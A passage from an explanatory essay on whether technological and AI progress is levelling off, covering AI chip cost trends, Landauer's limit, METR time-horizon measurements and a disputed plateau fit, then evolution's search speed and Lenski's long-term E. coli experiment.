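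If the comparison covers about 21 doublings, each took about 15% more research effort than the one before. As a rough forecast, a fixed number of researchers would take about 15% longer to achieve each doubling than the last, and after five doublings the doubling time would be twice as long. Growth would keep slowing without reaching a ceiling, so it would follow neither Kurzweil's exponential nor Modis's S-curve. To prevent this slowdown, the industry has to keep adding researchers or make each one much more productive.

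### AI chips in 2025 and 2026

The chips that matter most for brain parity are now those that companies buy for AI. In *Trends in AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of these chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. But it found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because the data cover only three years, the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.3 years.

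A comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance, or a little over five doublings in nine years.

Energy efficiency is improving more slowly. Leading machine learning hardware becomes 40% more efficient each year, which implies a doubling about every two years (Rahman, 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*), compared with every 1.6 years for computers in general between 1946 and 2009. The speed of AI chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, has doubled every 2.3 years (Rahman, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*).

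These rates are exponential but well below those Kurzweil expected. In 2001 he reported a doubling time of one year and thought it would keep shrinking. On that basis he predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, his figure for one brain, around 2023. Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 implies at most about 10<sup>14</sup> 16-bit operations per second for $1,000. Even after allowing for inflation since 2001, this is about 100 times less than he predicted. At the present doubling time, closing the gap would take about 11 more years.

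Total computing power has grown much faster than this, mainly because companies are spending more. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks rose about 16-fold, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter rose about 40-fold. Measured in doublings, about three quarters of that growth came from spending and one quarter from better chips.

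The largest training runs have also grown mainly through higher spending. Since 2020, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from getting more computation per dollar.

Spending looks likely to level off long before chip technology does. The computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. With chips improving by 49% a year, this requires spending to rise by about two thirds a year. Five more years at that rate would bring yearly spending on AI chips to about $3 trillion, close to the output of the French economy. If spending stopped rising, growth in computing power would drop sharply to the 49% a year that better chips provide, but it would still be exponential.

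### The distance to physical limits

Modis also proposes a way to find our position on the larger S-curve that, in his view, contains all the smaller ones. The smaller curves last longest near the middle of the larger curve and get shorter towards its end, so if products change three times as fast as they used to, the technology is about 87% exhausted. But the smaller curves are equally short near the beginning, when the technology is only 13% exhausted, so the method works only if we already know that the middle has passed.

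Modis assumed that the number of transistors on a chip would level off by the late 2020s, at no more than eight times its 2012 level. The largest chips of 2012 had about 7 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion, so his ceiling was too low. But the count doubled only once every three years, which supports his expectation of a slowdown.

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil objects that transistor counts measure only one generation of hardware and that the right measure is calculations per second per dollar. This is a good answer to the forecast about chips. He dismisses the larger S-curve because computing has already passed smoothly through several generations, but the early part of a larger S-curve would look just as smooth. His better argument is an estimate, based on the physics of computation, that performance per dollar can still improve by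 a factor of trillions before it reaches a ceiling.

The best-known physical limit concerns energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information must produce heat. A stored bit can be 0 or 1, but an erased bit is always 0, so erasure turns two possible states into one. This lowers the entropy of the memory, roughly the number of states it could be in. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must absorb at least

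E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, Landauer's limit is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit.

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, performs about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second on 1,000 watts. Each operation uses about 4.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, roughly 150 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit at room temperature. How much chips can still improve depends on other assumptions.

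| Assumption | Possible gain in efficiency | Years to reach it at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation erases one bit | 150 million times | 56 |
| Each operation erases 1,000 bits | 150,000 times | 35 |
| 1,000 bits, each at 100 times Landauer's limit | 1,500 times | 22 |

The first row is unrealistic, because ordinary circuits erase many bits to multiply two numbers. The last row roughly allows for reliability, since heat would constantly flip switches that ran at Landauer's limit. Moving data along wires also takes energy, so the practical ceiling may be lower still. Even the first row is far below a factor of trillions, so Kurzweil's estimate requires more than efficient versions of today's chips. Reversible computing avoids erasing information, so it could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit allows for ordinary circuits, but nobody has yet built a reversible computer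 that competes with ordinary chips.

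## Whether AI capability is levelling off

The abilities of AI systems could level off before the computing power used to train them does. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI abilities might already be levelling off. To judge their argument, we need a measure of ability that can keep rising, which most AI tests don't provide.

### Why percentage scores always flatten

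Most tests report the share of questions a system answers correctly. Small improvements add little to this score when a system fails nearly all the questions or already answers nearly all of them correctly. The score therefore follows an S-curve as ability rises, even if ability is nowhere near a ceiling.

This happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Tier 4, its hardest part, came out in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

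Suppose ability rose perfectly steadily over those 14 months, in the sense that the odds of solving a problem grew by the same factor every month. The odds went from 1 to 19 against to about 41 to 1 in favour, so they doubled roughly every six weeks. The scores would then have been:

| Months after launch | Score | Gain since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | |
| 3.5 | 21.7% | 16.7 points |
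| 7 | 59.4% | 37.7 points |
| 10.5 | 88.5% | 29.1 points |
| 14 | 97.6% | 9.1 points |

The gain drops from 38 points to 9, although the odds improved by the same factor in every period. The test had almost run out of problems that could show further progress, so someone who saw only the scores might wrongly think that progress was ending.

### How METR measures the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their capability by time horizon, which has no fixed maximum. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

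METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's time horizon and β is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If β is 1, a system with a two-hour horizon completes 80% of half-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks. This curve is also logistic, but it describes one system's results on tasks of different lengths and has no bearing on how horizons change over time.

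The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people. AI systems are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. A system's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

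METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against each leading system's release date, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a linear trend in the horizons themselves or a hyperbola, which rises faster than any exponential. METR also considered a logistic curve but rejected it because growth showed no sign of slowing, and without slowing any estimate of the ceiling is unreliable.

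### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's own data but reached a different result. They fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled as leading, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

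They also proposed a reason for a slowdown. Their second model splits ability into two parts. Base ability comes mostly from training larger models on more data. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The two parts multiply:

horizon = c × base × (1 + g × reasoning)

The constants c and g set the scale, and reasoning counts as zero in models without it. Base ability and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

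On this account, base ability was already levelling off in 2024 because further scaling had become too expensive. Gains from reasoning then hid the slowdown, and growth will stop unless another breakthrough of similar size follows.

### How staggered S-curves multiply

An invented example shows how two S-curves can combine to look like one exponential. Overall capability is base ability times (1 + reasoning). Base ability starts at about 1, reaches its inflection point in year 5 and has a ceiling of 32. Reasoning starts at about 1/32, reaches its inflection point in year 10 and has the same ceiling. Both double every year at first.

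| Year | Base ability | 1 + reasoning | Product | Pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 31.5 | 32 |
| 7 | 25.6 | 4.6 | 117 | 128 |
| 10 | 31.0 | 17.0 | 528 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

By year 7 base ability has reached 80% of its ceiling, but the product is only 9% below the exponential. By year 10 the product is half the exponential's value, and it less than doubles over the next five years. Unlike successive generations of hardware, which replace one another, the new technology here multiplies what the old one achieved and still depends on it.

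Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler case, the product of k identical S-curves whose inflection points come at equal intervals. Before the earliest inflection point, all k factors grow exponentially and the product grows as e<sup>kx</sup>, where x is time. As each factor levels off, it stops adding to the growth rate, which falls in steps from k towards zero. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling. With two factors that each double every year, the product at first quadruples every year, then doubles, then stops growing.

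The theorem shows that a plateau can come soon after years of rapid growth. The theorem gives no reason to expect one, because the number of factors is an assumption. If researchers find a third factor, growth continues, and Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely that is.

The theorem also predicts that the doubling time gets longer whenever a factor levels off, but METR's doubling time got shorter after reasoning models appeared. The fitted model can allow for this because the 1 in its formula lets reasoning start to matter late, but the theorem omits that term.

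### Problems with the fit

The S-curve fits the past better than METR's exponential does, but this is much weaker evidence of levelling off than it looks. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for the single S-curve and 340 for the exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

Both errors come from the same 15 models used to fit the curves, so the comparison doesn't test prediction. An S-curve with a high enough ceiling is almost identical to an exponential, so if both are fitted in the same way, the S-curve can always match past data at least as well, whether or not growth is slowing.

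METR fitted its curve by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the raw times and then used raw times to compare the results. A 10% error is 12 seconds on a two-minute horizon and 14 minutes on GPT-5's. Because the errors are squared, the second counts more than 4,000 times as much as the first, so the newest few models determine almost the whole curve. Over the short period those models cover, raw horizons rise in nearly a straight line, which resembles the middle of an S-curve. Logarithms suit the question better, because on a logarithmic scale a falling growth rate bends the curve wherever in the series it occurs.

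Ge and colleagues' own results show how much the fitting method matters. When they replaced the S-curves in the two-part model with exponentials, its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's exponential. This version could have matched METR's exponential, which is the same model with the reasoning term set to zero. It did worse because they fitted it to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks and then scored it on horizons.

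The inflection date for reasoning is the least reliable of the three. It falls almost seven months after the newest model in the data, and only about half of the 15 models could reason. A curve fitted only to data from before the inflection point can place that point almost anywhere, as the earlier examples showed.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say their aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts", not to make a rigorous one of their own. They do show that fragility, since a few years of data cannot rule out a plateau. In their conclusion, however, they go further and describe the growth as "plateauing or possibly linear".

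### What later models showed

The single S-curve failed almost immediately. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which this curve places on 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to it must level off below about four and a half hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 above that limit, at 4 hours 50 minutes, the figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR had published a result for that model in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper's 15 models don't include it.

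Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's range for it was 5 to 66 hours, entirely above the ceiling. In May, Astral Codex Ten published a chart of the fitted curve that marked the next model to appear as a miss.

These models don't test the two-part forecast, because it agreed with METR's until July 2026. Extended at METR's original pace, GPT-5's horizon reaches about 7 hours by that month. A curve just past its last inflection point can roughly double, so the forecast implies a ceiling of about 14 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that in November METR found recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, nearly three times the implied ceiling.

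By then METR was having trouble measuring such long horizons. It expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but in February it described even the larger set as "nearly saturated". Since May METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The cause is the same as with FrontierMath. When a model solves nearly every task, too few failures remain to show where its success rate drops to half.

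The results also become more sensitive to small choices in the analysis. In March METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with much longer tasks on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Estimating how long a month-long task takes avoids having to hire an expert for a month, but the estimate could easily be wrong.

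Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the analysis couldn't test whether METR had used stronger experts on the harder tasks. Dividing Astra's 40-hour horizon by 2.3 gives about 17 hours, which is far above the ceiling of the single S-curve but only slightly above that of the two-part model.

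Reported doubling times have shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and Faisal gives the one from November 2026.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019, as estimated in early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

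An S-curve past its inflection point would produce the opposite pattern. But a shorter doubling time doesn't always mean faster progress, because the time horizon has distortions of its own. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This can't explain the recent speed-up, because leading models had already passed that range by 2025.

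Time horizons might also be distorted at the long end of the scale. In January 2026 METR described an argument that a system able to do anything a person can would have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. If so, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially, even if the underlying ability improves at a steady pace.

### Work that is hard to check

All of this concerns tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR's November update also included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did make some progress on this task. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above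 the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

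Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest case that METR's trend misleads people about ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published data on AI performance on their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the data imply horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

A gap this large shows that AI is much less useful in practice than one would expect from METR's figures, but it isn't evidence of a plateau. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon for real work would trail METR's by a year and a half. Naam's evidence on growth is more relevant, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that continues, AI could be improving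 much more slowly at real work than on METR's tasks, though four months at one company is a very short record. Employees may also give better models messier work, which would hide some of the improvement.

METR found similar exponential trends, at different levels, in other kinds of task. It also found that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

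### What could end the growth

Money is the most obvious limit, since no company's budget can keep up with the rising cost of training for long. Electricity is a related limit, because training computation has grown so much faster than chip efficiency that a run of the same length needs about 3.6 times as much power each year. Five years of that growth would take a training run from 100 megawatts to about 60 gigawatts, almost twice Britain's average electricity demand.

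Useful training data may also run short. Much recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the answer immediately. Training a model to choose research directions this way is much harder, because success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. Researchers have kept finding new ways to generate data so far. Alexander points out that nobody knows how long they can continue, which is one reason he falls back on the "as long again" rule.

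Some of the recent speed may also be temporary because reinforcement learning began as a small part of the computing used in training, so companies could expand it much faster than their total computing budgets. Once it makes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. Growth would then return to roughly its earlier pace, a milder version of what Ge and colleagues expected from reasoning.

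Research could also get harder, as it did in the chip industry. AI companies would then need ever more researchers, or more productive ones, to keep up the present pace of progress.

### What could speed it up

AI itself may supply that productivity. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and were randomly assigned to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing only the model. The pilot used a single task with an easily measured goal, so the result probably overstates the gain for research as a whole.

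The broadest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal test results and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in computing didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

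The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. But even 1.1 is an acceleration, and a plateau would require a figure well below 1.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. It compounds only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than it makes the next improvement harder. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights METR's finding of no clear bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far.

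Human judgement could become such a bottleneck. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from adding cores to a chip, also applies to research. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their usual speed, AI can make research at most five times as fast, however quickly it does the rest. If their share falls to a twentieth, the limit rises to 20 times.

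## How natural selection searches in parallel

A population can test many gene variants at the same time, but a useful one then needs many generations to spread, and some improvements are useless until others have spread first. As with Amdahl's law in parallel computing, a larger population helps less when these sequential steps, rather than the testing of variants, are the slow part of the search.

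### How one variant spreads

Each new gene variant begins as a mutation, a copying error in one organism. Natural selection tests the variant by how many offspring inherit it. If it spreads to every member of the population, it has reached fixation.

Each test is very noisy. Suppose carriers of a variant leave 1 + s offspring on average, while other organisms leave one. If the advantage s is 3%, carriers average 1.03 offspring, but luck affects any one carrier's number far more than the advantage does. If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for independent chance events, a carrier has a 36% chance of leaving none. A biologist would have to count the offspring of about 4,400 carriers to distinguish a 3% advantage clearly from chance.

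Most helpful variants therefore disappear soon after they arise. Let p be the chance that a new one survives. It dies out only if the line founded by every one of the first carrier's offspring dies out, which gives

1 − p = e<sup>−(1 + s)p</sup>

For small s, the solution is close to p = 2s.

Once a variant has a few hundred carriers, luck matters much less. Its share f of the population then grows at the rate

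df/dt = s f (1 − f)

The share of a population carrying a beneficial mutation grows logistically, with a ceiling of 1. If the mutation has a selective advantage s, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread from one carrier to all but one in a population of N.

*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a 2007 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies both formulas to a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000. The chance of fixation is 2 × 0.03, or 6%, and fixation takes 2 × 11.5/0.03, or about 768 generations. A 1% advantage in a population of a million, roughly the number of humans in hunter-gatherer times, would need 2,763 generations, or almost 70,000 years at 25 years per generation.

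### What a larger population buys

If the population of 100,000 were a thousand times as large, the chance of fixation would still be 6%, because it doesn't depend on N. The logarithm of N would rise only from 11.5 to 18.4, so the variant would take about 1,228 generations to spread, 460 more than before.

The supply of mutations changes much more. Yudkowsky assumes one copying error per 100 million positions in the genome per generation. At that rate, a mutation at a given position appears about once in 1,000 generations in the smaller population and once per generation in the larger one.

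| | Population of 100,000 | Population of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| New copies of the mutation per generation | 0.001 | 1 |
| Average wait for a copy that will spread | 16,667 generations | 17 generations |
| Time to spread | 768 generations | 1,228 generations |
| Total | about 17,400 generations | about 1,250 generations |

The larger population gets the improvement 14 times as fast, entirely because it waits less time for the mutation to appear. The mutation doesn't spread any faster. Waiting makes up only about 1% of the larger population's total time, so enlarging it further would save almost nothing on this improvement. But an even larger population could wait for many other mutations at the same time, and would find more of them.

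Slow spread matters most when improvements build on one another. The number of steps that must happen in sequence is the serial depth of the search. Yudkowsky describes a variant B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that also carry variant A. When 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%, so B is unlikely to spread until A is common.

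Selection can begin to favour B before A reaches fixation. In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky grants that selection would favour B significantly once half the population carried A. On the logistic curve, A reaches that point in half the time it takes to reach fixation, or 384 generations in the first example. A chain of ten steps overlapping in this way would take about 4,200 generations instead of 7,700, not counting the waits for mutations. In the population of 100 million, it would take about 6,800.

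### Competing improvements

The formulas follow one variant at a time, but in a large population several beneficial mutations spread at once. If the organisms reproduce by copying themselves, the lineages carrying these mutations compete. When one bacterium carries mutation A and another carries mutation B, B is lost if A reaches fixation, meaning that the whole population carries it. McDonald (2019), in *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, calls this clonal interference and defines it as slower fixation caused by competition between lineages that each carry a beneficial mutation.

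Natural selection's parallel search can be very wasteful. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started growing 12 populations of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, which are still evolving. Each population starts the day with about 5 million cells. *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* uses an estimate from this experiment of 1.7 beneficial mutations per million genomes, which comes to at least eight new ones per generation in each population.

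In *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009) identified a beneficial mutation that spread through its population between generations 500 and 1,500 and raised fitness by about 5%. Fitness in this experiment is a ratio of growth rates, so a 5% gain means about 3.5% more descendants per generation. The formula then predicts nearly 900 generations to fixation, which is a good match for such a simple model. But if every beneficial mutation were as good as this one, about 500 others would survive their risky early generations in the same period, and almost all of them would then lose to a competitor.

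Mutations also spread in groups. *Pervasive genetic hitchhiking and clonal interference in forty evolving yeast populations* tracked whole genomes over 1,000 generations and found "cohorts" of mutations moving through a population together, often with several cohorts competing. Beneficial mutations often spread alongside others that had no obvious benefit. Selection can't separate the useful mutations in a cohort from the useless ones while they stay in the same genome.

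### What sex adds to the search

Sexual reproduction separates and recombines genes, giving each offspring a mixture of its parents' genes. In a population of 100,000, 10% of organisms might carry A, another 10% B, and none both. If they mate at random and each offspring inherits each gene from a randomly chosen parent, about 500 members of the next generation will have both. Without sex, B would have to arise again by mutation in one of the 10,000 carriers of A, which would take about 10,000 generations on average at Yudkowsky's error rate.

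We can also measure this benefit in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, considers two parents with 16 children, of whom only two survive to reproduce. Keeping one child in eight is 3 bits of selection, which the essay calls the speed limit on evolution.

David MacKay, a physicist at Cambridge University, showed in 1999 that sexual populations can gain information through selection much faster than asexual ones. In his model, a genome is a string of G positions, each right or wrong, and fitness is the number that are right. The fitter half of the offspring survives each generation, which is one bit of selection. A population without sex gains about one bit per generation at best, while one with sex can gain on the order of √G bits.

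Recombination keeps producing variation for selection to use. Suppose a genome has a million positions, half of them right, and parents' genes mix freely. The number of right positions then varies among offspring with a standard deviation of about 500. Keeping the better half of the offspring raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or up to 400 positions in one generation. If offspring are instead near copies of their parents, they differ by only a few new mutations, so keeping the better half gains very little.

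MacKay's model favors sexual reproduction by letting every position contribute separately, whereas real genes interact, and genes close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together. But it shows that a cap of a few bits per generation can't hold for sexual species in general. In a more general treatment, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove a bound on how much information a population can accumulate per generation. They find that selection needs the least variation in fitness per bit when it acts weakly on each position in the genome, so a broad search works best when it improves many genes slightly at the same time.

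Recombination also breaks up good combinations, so it is an odd way to search for the best organism. The computer scientists Adi Livnat and Christos Papadimitriou take up this puzzle in *Sex as an Algorithm* (2016). Some computer search methods, called genetic algorithms, imitate sex. Others are closer to asexual evolution, such as simulated annealing, which makes small random changes to one design and keeps most of the good ones. The asexual kind usually finds better solutions, yet almost all plants and animals reproduce sexually.

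Livnat and Papadimitriou answer that sex is good at finding something else, namely genes that work well in many different combinations. A particular combination lasts for one lifetime, but a gene passes through thousands of bodies, and selection acts on its average performance. When selection is weak, each variant's share of the population changes by

new share = old share × (1 + average advantage) / (population average of the same quantity)

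Computer scientists call this rule multiplicative weights, a standard method for learning which of several options to rely on. It works well, but each life is such a noisy test that it may take thousands of organisms to judge one gene reliably. The number of organisms is therefore a misleading count of the designs that evolution has tested.

### The cost of selection

In 1957 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a limit based on deaths. For a variant to spread, organisms without it have to die or leave fewer offspring. While a share f of the population carries the variant, this removes a fraction s(1 − f) of the population every generation. Over the whole spread, the total is

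∫ s(1 − f) dt = ln(N)

times the population size. The advantage s cancels out, because a weaker advantage costs fewer deaths per generation over proportionately more generations. For a population of 100,000, the total is about 11.5 times the population.

Fixing a variant takes more deaths from selection in organisms with two copies of each gene, especially if the variant helps only those that inherit it from both parents. Haldane took a total of 30 times the population as typical. If a species can survive losing 10% of its members to selection each generation, it can complete one fixation per 300 generations. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated roughly 6 million years ago, or 300,000 generations at 20 years each. On Haldane's figures, selection could have fixed only about 1,000 new variants in the human lineage since then.

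This limit assumes that each variant needs its own separate deaths to spread. John Maynard Smith objected in 1968 that one death can help many variants spread. If organisms compete for a limited number of places, the losers tend to carry more of the inferior variants, and selection acts against all those variants at once. MacKay's model works in the same way. Haldane's figure is a reasonable guide when selection acts on genes one at a time, but it's too strict for a sexual population in which many variants are spreading at once.

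### Searching a very large space

A faster search helps little when there are too many possibilities to test. A gene 1,000 letters long, written in the four letters of DNA, has 4<sup>1000</sup> possible sequences, about 10<sup>602</sup>. Evolution can have tested only a negligible fraction of them. Searching in parallel hardly helps with so many, because a thousand times as many organisms could test every sequence of a gene only about five letters longer.

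In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues studied how the time needed to find a sequence with a new function depends on the sequence's length. On many fitness landscapes (ways fitness could depend on the sequence), this time grows exponentially with length, even when there are many suitable targets and selection favours sequences closer to one.

They also found a way to shorten the search. Suppose the genome repeatedly produces copies of a sequence that is already close to a target, for example by duplicating an existing gene. Most copies mutate in useless directions, but new ones keep starting from the same good point. If the target is three particular changes away in a 1,000-letter gene, there are about 4.5 billion ways to make three changes, a manageable number for bacteria. The search time then grows only as a power of the sequence's length.

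If this is how evolution usually finds new functions, its designs owe much of their quality to good starting points that earlier evolution provided. This weakens the argument that because evolution tested vast numbers of designs, engineers can't match the result. Engineers can also start with something that nearly works, and they can choose where to start.

### Whether evolution's progress levels off

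Biologists long expected evolution in a constant environment to run out of improvements. In *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007) called a plateau in fitness "the most consistent result" of more than two decades of experiments. Lenski's experiment with bacteria is the longest test of this view.

Every day, someone moves 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where the bacteria grow on a small amount of glucose until it runs out. They multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the team freezes samples, which it can revive later to compete against their descendants. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that the experiment moved to Texas in 2022 and returned in 2025. *Return of the coli*, a post on the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's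 website, announces the freezing of the 82,500-generation samples.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. Both slow down over time, but only one has a ceiling. With t in generations and the ancestor's fitness as 1, the curves are

hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)<sup>0.095</sup>

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
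|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 1 million | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | 1.70 | 4.34 |

The power law fitted better than the hyperbola, and it also did better on the harder test of prediction. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law accurately predicted later fitness, while the hyperbola consistently underestimated it. Forecasters who fit S-curves to early data on technology also tend to underestimate later improvement.

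*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then reported more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1%. The hyperbola had predicted 1.3% and the power law 3.9%, so even the power law, which has no ceiling, slightly underestimated the gain.

Under the power law, fitness has no ceiling but grows extremely slowly. It reaches twice the ancestor's level after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years in the laboratory, and four times the ancestor's level after about 420 million generations, or 175,000 years. Each further doubling takes roughly 1,500 times as long as everything before it. For most practical purposes, this growth would be hard to tell from a plateau, although it follows neither an S-curve nor an exponential.

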